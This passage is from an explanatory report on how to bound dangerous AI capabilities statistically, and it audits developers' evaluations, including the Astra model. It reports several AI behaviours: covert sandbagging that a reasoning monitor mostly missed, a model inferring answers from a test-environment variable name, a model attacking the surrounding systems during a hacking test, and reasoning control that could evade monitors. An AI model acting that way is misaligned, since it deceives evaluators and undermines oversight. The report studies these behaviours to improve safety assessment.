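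Suppose evaluators give this test to 1,000 models, some of which succeed 1% of the time while the rest can't do the task at all. If 500 have the capability, about 25 of them will fail every trial, along with the 500 that lack it, so just under 5% of the models that fail every trial have the capability. That share is 31% if 900 models have the capability and 0.05% if only ten do, although the confidence bound is 1% in all three cases.

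### How much a failed test should change the odds

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that the model has the capability divided by the probability that it doesn't. Bayes' theorem then says

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the result is for a model with the capability and for a model without it. Kaur gives it for a clean result in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If one trial detects the capability with probability q₁ in a model that has it, and gives a positive result with probability q₀ in a model that doesn't, then after n independent failures the likelihood ratio is

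[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A trial can be a single prompt, a session with an expert or a whole evaluation, as long as q₁ and q₀ are defined for the same kind of trial.

Suppose a procedure finds the capability 70% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent, and the evaluators start from even odds. One failure to find the capability multiplies the odds by 0.3, which lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to 23%. Three independent failures multiply the odds by 0.027, which lowers the probability to 2.6%.

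The same number of prompts without a harmful answer can be strong or weak evidence that a model is acceptable, depending on how often dangerous and acceptable models give harmful answers. If a dangerous model gives them to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%, then 520 prompts without a harmful answer multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by 14. If both rates are ten times lower, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds within a given testing budget. With 100,000 prompts, and an acceptable model half as harmful as a dangerous one, a result with no harmful answers can halve the odds that the model is dangerous only if the dangerous model's rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Reanalysing the same results can't raise the ceiling, so evaluators need either more trials or a procedure that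 better distinguishes the two kinds of model.

### Measuring the detection rate with a positive control

Evaluators need separate evidence for the 70% detection rate, because they can't estimate it from a test that found nothing. They can measure the rate by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. The control could be an older model whose ability is well documented, or one that researchers have trained to hide a skill. According to Kaur, AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure finds the capability in them.

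If the procedure succeeds in 14 of 20 runs on the control, the best estimate of the detection rate q₁ is 70%, but the one-sided 95% lower bound is 49%. After three failures, the probability that the model has the capability would be 2.6% with a detection rate of 70% and 12% with a rate of 49%. An analyst who starts with a uniform prior for q₁ and averages over its plausible values gets 4.0%.

Twenty runs on one control also can't show whether the procedure works on other models. Suppose it always finds the capability in seven out of ten capable models and never finds it in the other three. Its average detection rate is 70%, but after one failure the probability that the model has the capability is 23%, and repeating the test doesn't lower it. To distinguish this procedure from one that works 70% of the time on every model, evaluators need several runs on each of several different controls.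 Even then, the measured rate will be too high if the model under test recognises the evaluation and underperforms while the controls do not.

Evaluators also need q₀, which is how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models. Reports on adversarial testing often give an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw out harmful behaviour, but a high rate alone does not show that the test is powerful. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both dangerous and acceptable models, the likelihood ratio is one and a failed attack is no evidence of safety. In Kaur's invented example, an attack that works on 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones has to fail five times to lower the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 7.6. If it worked on only 10% of acceptable models, a single failure would lower them by a factor of nine.

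Kaur also argues that a clean benchmark result is almost no evidence about whether a model could produce a harmful output under any elicitation, because a model with a rarely triggered ability would nearly always produce the same clean result. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at about one however many prompts the benchmark has. This is often right for practical test sizes but not in general, since with any positive detection rate, enough failed prompts would bring the ratio close to zero. If one benchmark prompt in a million would reveal the ability, 520 failed prompts give a likelihood ratio of 0.9995 and 100,000 give 0.90, and it would take about three million to reach 0.05. If the ability appears only with a tool that the benchmark doesn't provide, the ratio is one for a benchmark of any size. A reproducible success, by contrast, can multiply the odds that the model has the ability by up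 to 100 if the procedure gives a false alarm 1% of the time.

### How low the probability needs to be

Whether 2.6% is low enough depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let L be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing has the lower expected cost if

P(capability present) × L ≤ P(capability absent)

which means that the odds after the test must be at most 1/L. If the odds before the test were O₀, the likelihood ratio must be at most

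1/(L · O₀)

If a regulator considers a dangerous release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and starts from even odds, the ratio must be at most 0.01, so the probability that the model has the capability has to fall below about 1%. With the procedure that detects 70% of capable models, three failures to detect the capability are not enough, but a fourth brings the probability down to 0.8%. With a fixed list of prompts, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful answer to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so half as often. If the higher rate is 0.01% instead, the regulator needs 92,097 prompts.

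People will disagree about the cost ratio, especially when the harm could be a pandemic. But every decision to release or withhold a model implies some range of cost ratios and prior odds.

### The floor that more testing can't lower

So far the example has assumed that every capable model would eventually fail to hide its ability from the procedure. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the capability, if present, is hidden from every test of this kind, perhaps because the model underperforms deliberately or the evaluators lack an essential tool. A capable model then fails n tests with probability

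0.05 + 0.95 · 0.3ⁿ

The table gives the probability that the model has the capability after a number of failures, starting from even odds.

| Failed tests | Capability never hidden | 5% chance that it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 25% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 4.8% |

After three failures, most of the remaining probability that the capability exists comes from the chance that it is hidden, and no number of further tests brings the total below 4.8%. The regulator who needs 1% therefore could not release this model on the basis of this procedure alone. To reach 1%, the regulator would have to cut the chance of a hidden capability from 5% to 1%, or have reason to start from prior odds of one to five or lower.

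Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg describe the same problem for catastrophic risks in general. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a report which puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

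In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and serious errors are more common than retractions. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Ord and colleagues recommend checking separately for mistakes in the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations. In an AI evaluation,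 the evaluators might be wrong that every attack needs a certain step, might treat related trials as independent, or might have a bug in their grading script.

The milestone bound for "Implement paper" is 1 in 2,700, but the overall chance of success could be higher if the milestones left out a route. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they did, and that the agent would then succeed in 1% of runs. If the success rate is otherwise 1 in 2,700, the overall chance of success is about 1 in 750. Running more trials to halve the 1 in 2,700 would lower the overall chance only to about 1 in 860.

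Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for error in an argument nearly always raises a tiny risk estimate, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme case. A physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger, so the figure can't serve as an overall estimate of the risk.

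Doubt about assumptions sets a floor on the probability that the capability exists, but a second argument with independent flaws lowers that floor. If a capability has a 5% chance of being hidden from automated tests, and independently a 5% chance of being hidden from a trial with human participants, 0.25% of capable models would escape both. With even prior odds, the floor falls from 4.8% to about 0.25%. But the two arguments would fail together if the model recognised evaluations and underperformed in both.

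### Worst-case priors in software reliability

Engineers who certify software for nuclear reactors and aircraft have long had to show that malfunctions almost never happen. The same mathematics applies to capability evaluations, where the rare event is a success by the model. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that a passenger aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. By the rule of three, showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. The paper concluded that no method could validate reliability this high for complex software. Combining tests with evidence about design and past products helped, but not enough.

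Combining different kinds of evidence normally requires a full prior distribution, which experts find hard to give. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who will state only one point of it, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. The worst belief that fits this statement puts the remaining 1% on software that always fails. The expected chance of failure on the next use is then just over 1%, about a thousand times the expert's bound. Almost all of that chance comes from the 1% of doubt, as in the example with the hidden capability.

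Test results can reduce this doubt. In conservative Bayesian inference, analysts state only the beliefs they can justify, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, update each one on the test results and report the most pessimistic answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the basic case, which is easy to apply to AI. Suppose evaluators are 75% confident that a model's success rate is at most 0.1%, and want to claim that it is at most 1%. The worst prior puts 75% on a rate of exactly 0.1% and 25% on a rate just above 1%, where the danger is hardest to detect. After 299 failures and no successes, even this prior gives a 97.8% probability that the rate is at most 1%. The calculation uses Kaur's likelihood ratio again, with 1% as q₁ and 0.1% as q₀.

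Salako and Zhao also allow for the possibility that trials are related. Let θ be the prior probability that the software never malfunctions, φ the probability that trials tend to turn out alike, and b the rate that the analysts want to rule out. However many tests go well, the guaranteed confidence can't exceed

θ / (θ + (1 − b) · φ)

With θ at 70%, φ at 5% and a very small b, the limit is about 93%. This limit is another form of the floor in the earlier example, because a long run without failures can mean either that the software is perfect or that the tests couldn't have revealed a fault.

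If the evaluators can't assign any probability to a success rate of exactly zero, further failed attempts by the model can lower their confidence that it is safe. Suppose the evaluators in the AI example also see a 2% chance that the trials are completely dependent. Their guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 1% rises to about 95.5% after 500 failures, then falls to 65% after 3,000. In the worst case, a "safe" model still succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so 3,000 failures in a row begin to suggest dependent trials more than a safe model.

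This fall disappears if the evaluators can justify some probability that the success rate is zero. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) studies the equivalent claim for software simple enough that it might never fail in a given environment. A language model could in principle produce almost any text, so its success rate may never be exactly zero, but a rate of 1 in 10⁴⁶ is zero for practical purposes.

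A justified probability that the capability is absent also greatly improves bounds on repeated attempts. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a general solution for the chance that software will survive a number of future uses. One special case, which Strigini and Povyakalo studied in 2013, needs only the prior probability that the failure rate is zero. Applied to a model that has failed every trial, it gives these worst-case chances that an attacker will succeed at least once:

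| Prior probability that the capability is absent | As many attempts as trials | Ten times as many | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 10% |

Without a prior, the 95% confidence bounds for the same campaigns would all be 95% or higher. The improvement comes from the claim that the capability may be completely absent, so evaluators need good evidence for that claim.

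Worst-case priors can require much more evidence. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an analyst with a uniform prior needs 4,602 uses without a malfunction to be 99% sure that the next 46 will go well. An analyst who keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, needs 46,861. The result still depends strongly on the probabilities the analyst keeps. The worst prior also depends on the claim, so a prior that is cautious about the success rate may not be cautious about the chance of surviving a campaign.

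The methods carry over less well when the test differs from real use. Reactor engineers can often describe the demands a protection system will face and sample tests from them. Evaluators can't sample attacks this way, so they would also have to state their beliefs about the gap between the tested rate and the reachable rate.

Researchers on self-driving cars have proposed expanding deployment as evidence of safety accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". A small early deployment limits the possible harm, and safe operation then supports a larger one. An AI developer could similarly expand access in stages, but misuse can be harder to notice than a car crash. Someone who has used a model to plan an attack may not be discovered for months.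 The developer must also be able to stop the deployment, so the approach would not work for open-weight models.

### Taking the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also treat uncertainty cautiously, but they use a full prior and look for the worst hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. They want to block dangerous actions by an AI system while it runs. Several hypotheses may fit the evidence but give different probabilities that an action would cause harm. If the true hypothesis is among them, the highest of these probabilities is an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

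Including every theory, however far-fetched, would block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories by their probability given the data, and keep each theory that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. They prove that if

α < δ · P(true theory)

where the last term is the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays on the list at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound on harm then holds at every step too, even if the data are not independent.

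They tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten actions, which exploded when a reward was too high. There were 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005. With very small α, the system rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. With α close to one, it rarely intervened and the machine often exploded.

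The method bounds the harm from an action, not the probability that a capability exists, but the example with the hidden capability shows what would happen if evaluators used it for the latter. After three failures, the probabilities are 93% that the capability is absent, 4.6% that it is present but hidden, and 2.4% that it is present and detectable. With α at 1%, the hidden capability stays on the list of hypotheses, so the upper bound on the probability of danger is 100%. With α at 5%, both dangerous hypotheses are removed and the bound is zero. The ordinary Bayesian probability of danger is 7%, which is more useful for weighing the consequences of a decision but depends more on the exact prior.

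The guarantee also fails if the true theory has a prior probability of zero, for example because nobody has thought of it. Bengio and colleagues list other unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to compute the probabilities for realistic theories, and how to correct for errors in a neural network that estimates these probabilities.

### Where a prior could come from

Evaluators can base a prior on earlier models. If none of eight similar models had the capability, Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior, gives the next one a 1 in 10 chance of having it. But the rule treats the models as interchangeable, and developers build each new model to be more capable than the last. Evaluators can correct for this using trends in benchmark scores and results on easier tasks, though both may fail to predict a sudden jump in capability. They also have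 to avoid counting evidence twice, for instance by using the model's failure on an easier task to set the prior and then again to lower the odds.

That leaves expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, accepts that such probabilities are imprecise and contested. It argues that risk managers commonly use them anyway and have no alternative when they must decide, since doing nothing is also a choice.

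A critic can fairly object that the prior then determines the answer. The table shows the probability that the model has the capability under three priors, using the procedure with a 70% detection rate and a 5% chance that the capability is hidden.

| Prior probability | After three failures | After unlimited failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 41% | 31% |

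A developer who starts with a 10% probability that the model is dangerous would release it under the regulator's 1% rule, and a critic who starts at 50% would not, although they agree about every test result. This disagreement remains when a report gives only the confidence bound, but readers can't see it. Suppose the regulator would release any model that fails all 299 trials, and a dangerous model would succeed on 1% of trials. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, that policy makes sense only when the prior probability of danger is below about 17%.

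Developers can make the dispute easier to judge by reporting the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can apply their own priors. They can also report the prior at which the decision would change. For three failures in the example, that prior is about 12%, and people may find it easier to agree on whether the prior probability is above or below 12% than on an exact value.

In the early 1990s, the designers of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, needed its software-based protection system to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could shut down the reactor if the software failed. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive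 testing later supported it at high confidence.

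## How developers and regulators use upper bounds

The dispute over Sizewell B concerned a stated failure rate, whereas AI developers usually describe the dangerous level of a capability in words. They test the model and announce that it is below that level, that it has reached it, or that they cannot rule out that it has. A developer needs an upper bound to show that a model is below the level, but a good demonstration is enough to show that the model has reached it. A developer who "cannot rule out" the capability lacks the evidence for an upper bound.

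OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model can reach Critical in hacking by finding unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and writing working attacks on them without human help. The definition gives no number for "many" and no success rate. A model that managed this once in a thousand attempts might or might not qualify, so failed trials alone can't settle whether a model is below the level.

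Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level such as High. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. In April 2025, after such a review, OpenAI announced that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach High in any of the three areas.

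Yet the framework calls any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to find an upper bound. The framework's two positions are compatible if the indicative threshold is far enough below the dangerous level. For example, if better tools could add at most 20 points to a model's score, a threshold 25 points below the dangerous score would still support a negative finding. OpenAI writes that its assessments account for this uncertainty, but it doesn't give the size of the allowance in its description of the evaluations.

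### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert judgement, but published no scores. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

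OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

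The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. It attributed this slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra, so the missing upper bound may not have been enough to cause it on its own.

The framework commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. If a model reaches Critical in hacking, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In the same text, OpenAI said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI still described a revision as future work.

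On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes the main evidence. In one test, Astra had to break into a widely used web browser. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it turned limited access to a hardened operating system into higher-level access within 12 hours.

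Irregular's outside tests alone would not have established this. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven challenges in the hardest tier, but seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on such challenges, so they don't contradict OpenAI's results.

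OpenAI had to judge that the ability would carry over to other systems, because a browser and an operating system may not count as "many" systems. The announcement gives no upper bound on how often Astra's attacks succeed, and OpenAI did not need one to conclude that the model had reached the threshold.

### Negative findings in the same report

The system card also reports that Astra is below the Critical level in biology and below High in self-improvement. These findings depend on upper bounds. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, based mainly on four written tests. Because the model refuses to answer some dangerous questions, the company also calculates a "conservative upper bound on performance" by counting refusals as correct answers.

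| Biology test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Counting refusals as correct raised the score for hands-on knowledge from well below the threshold to above it. But this adjustment doesn't account for chance or weak elicitation. On the test with published protocols, the adjusted score is almost nine points below the threshold. If the 108 questions are a random sample of such questions, the 95% upper bound on the score is just under 54%, which is very close to the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from the performance of 19 scientists. None of this changed the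 outcome for Astra, which exceeded the thresholds on the other three tests.

OpenAI used four tests of prediction and design, three of them new, to check whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology. Astra scored below the threshold on all of them. In one, it had to predict how well three newly found bat coronaviruses would enter cells through receptors from 35 mammals. The threshold was 0.75. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45. OpenAI calls the thresholds for the new tests preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

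In another test, the model predicts how mutations affect a human protein. OpenAI argues that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a low score may indicate that the model lacks Critical ability. As with any test of an easier step, the argument works only if an attacker would need the tested skill.

A low score can be misleading, as it was on an older test that OpenAI is retiring. In each task, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was always right, though the model was not told this. Picking one at random would have scored about 20%, but Astra scored 0% and the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, so Astra's score is poor evidence about its knowledge of proteins. One reason for retiring the test was that some earlier versions of Astra had inferred the number of right answers from a variable name in the test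 environment.

One of the self-improvement tests used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken its researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High. If that means it fixed 32 of the 41, the 95% upper bound on its success rate for similar bugs is about 88%. Unless the threshold is higher than that, Astra may have scored below it only by chance.

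Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to allow for. The framework calls for a method of elicitation that overcomes it, or else a conservative upper bound based on results without sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of multiple-choice questions and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, though it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Evaluators who can't tell which results are free of sandbagging can't calculate an upper bound from those results. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, which doesn't show that it underperformed in the real tests.

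### Precaution, comparison and early warning

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without them because it judged that model to be below the level of concern.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, criticised the reasoning behind this distinction. He noted that Anthropic repeatedly called Sonnet 4 less capable than Opus 4 without explaining how it had determined that Sonnet 4 was safe. If Opus 4 was well above the dangerous level, Sonnet 4 could have been above it too.

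Anthropic has continued to rely on comparisons between models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. As with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, any error in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one, and a model that is no better overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

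A negative finding can also depend on where the developer sets the threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), had already objected to a change in the definition of CB-2, which used to cover significant help to threat actors in general but now requires a model to "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists.

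Mowshowitz argues that this threshold is strictly harder to reach, and that the Opus 4.8 system card was wrong to call the change a clarification. He also doubts that a lack of such specialists is the only obstacle to a new biological weapon. If he is right about the definition, a model could have gone from above the threshold to below it while its test results, and any upper bound on its success rate in a specified task, stayed the same.

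Google DeepMind sets early-warning thresholds below the capability levels it considers dangerous. When a model crosses one, the company begins preparing for later versions that might reach the dangerous level. As with any schedule of repeated tests, the protection depends on how fast models improve between rounds and on whether the tests would detect a model that had already gone further.

### What the law requires

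The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025). The Code requires signatories to include a safety margin appropriate to each risk when they decide whether that risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in capability, safeguards that fail, and uncertainty in the assessment, including under-elicitation. Under the Code, evaluators should also elicit as much capability from the model as realistic misusers could.

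These provisions cover most of the reasons a bound on the tested rate can be lower than the reachable rate. But the Code does not set a numerical margin, a maximum success rate or a confidence level. Two developers could see a model fail the same hundred trials, choose different margins and reach opposite conclusions about releasing it. A regulator would then have to judge whether each margin was appropriate.

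California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that promised to rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence would be easier to hold to account than one that promised to keep risks "acceptable". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the European Code.

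SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments rather than actual practice, and SaferAI accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close some of the gaps with current knowledge.

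### Audits of published results

In his 2025 review of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Stein-Perlman found that the companies mostly failed to explain why their results implied safety. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat a human expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and its score on the fourth was near the maximum. OpenAI still judged o3 to be below the High threshold, and did not explain what result would have changed that judgment.

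For Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to weapons, but gave no human scores for comparison. The model's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that it was safe, but DeepMind did not state the threshold they had to stay below.

Stein-Perlman also gave examples of weak elicitation, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked. On part of a test of AI research, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model. METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic had cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. On DeepMind's only test of AI research, the model scored about 0.15 with one attempt and about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several.

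One commenter found Anthropic's very high thresholds defensible. He argued that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them and still be of little practical use. If so, a high score is weak evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results would have much influence on safeguards or releases. OpenAI's response to the August 2026 finding about Astra is evidence against that prediction, although the Hugging Face incident had already put the company under pressure.

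In a statistical audit, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi judged several negative findings underpowered. That judgment depends on how one translates the policies' wording into a rate, because policies seldom state a numerical threshold. Kaur's review of nine disclosures, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found exact counts of harmful outcomes and trials for only one result. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and it concerns how often models produce harmful outputs rather than what they are able to do.

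Kaur proposes a standard form for developers to fill in for each type of harm, with entries for the number of trials, how closely they are related, and the strongest claim the results support. If the harm may be too rare for any affordable benchmark to rule out, the developer would say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep some test questions secret and check whether each test could support the claim based on it.

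Even with better statistics, decisions would still require judgement. OpenAI's framework bases them on the "totality of available evidence", including how sound the test methods were. Astra's result on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for 41 known flaws in a browser component, shows why relying on the score alone can be misleading. Astra scored 100%, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that prior knowledge of published flaws had inflated the score, and built a new test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

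But a developer can use the same freedom to explain away results it dislikes. Outsiders can check for this more easily if the developer has stated in advance which results would change its mind. The Astra card partly does this by giving a threshold for each biology test and the source of that threshold, which answers part of Stein-Perlman's criticism.

### When models pass the hardest tests

Evaluators calculate upper bounds from a model's failures, and models fail less often as they improve. If a model succeeds in every trial, the upper bound on its success rate is 100%, and the test provides no upper limit on its ability to do harder tasks. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for the High level in hacking because models now do too well on them, and it is considering retiring two of the biology tests on which Astra exceeded the threshold.

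Developers may also keep using a test after it is no longer useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. Stein-Perlman found that when Anthropic reported on Claude Sonnet 3.7, it described a set of laboratory-biology questions as no longer valid for this purpose. It later reported that its Claude 4 models scored below the test's threshold, but did not repeat the warning.

Measures of task difficulty similarly become unreliable when a model fails too few of the hardest tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. Locating that point requires enough failures on long tasks. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

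The 55-hour figure is not a safe upper limit. The interval allows for chance variation in the results, but the test has too few tasks longer than 16 hours to check whether the curve has the right shape there. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were even harder to use as a limit because they varied widely depending on how cheating was treated.

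New tests can restore an upper bound for a while if models fail them and attackers would need the skills they measure. The seven challenges that Astra failed in Irregular's hardest tier are an example. But if nobody has a test that a model fails for lack of ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is incapable. The decision then depends on whether safeguards can keep people from using the ability and keep the model from misusing it.

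Anthropic made this shift explicit when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI similarly limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers at first.

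Developers also need upper bounds on how often safeguards fail, because an attacker has to get past them only once. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to talk models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The attacker would still face separate filters and monitoring. OpenAI also runs a test that gives an adaptive attacker a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. That result is closer to what developers need to know when deciding whether to release a model.

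Monitoring is supposed to catch what refusals miss, but the evidence that it works is also incomplete. In tests included in the Astra card, AISI found that the model was much better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning, which could help it evade monitors. AISI had limited time and did not test whether Astra evaded them, so it made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

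OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a difficult hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The announcement's text doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound from it. On 9 September OpenAI added a clarification to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.
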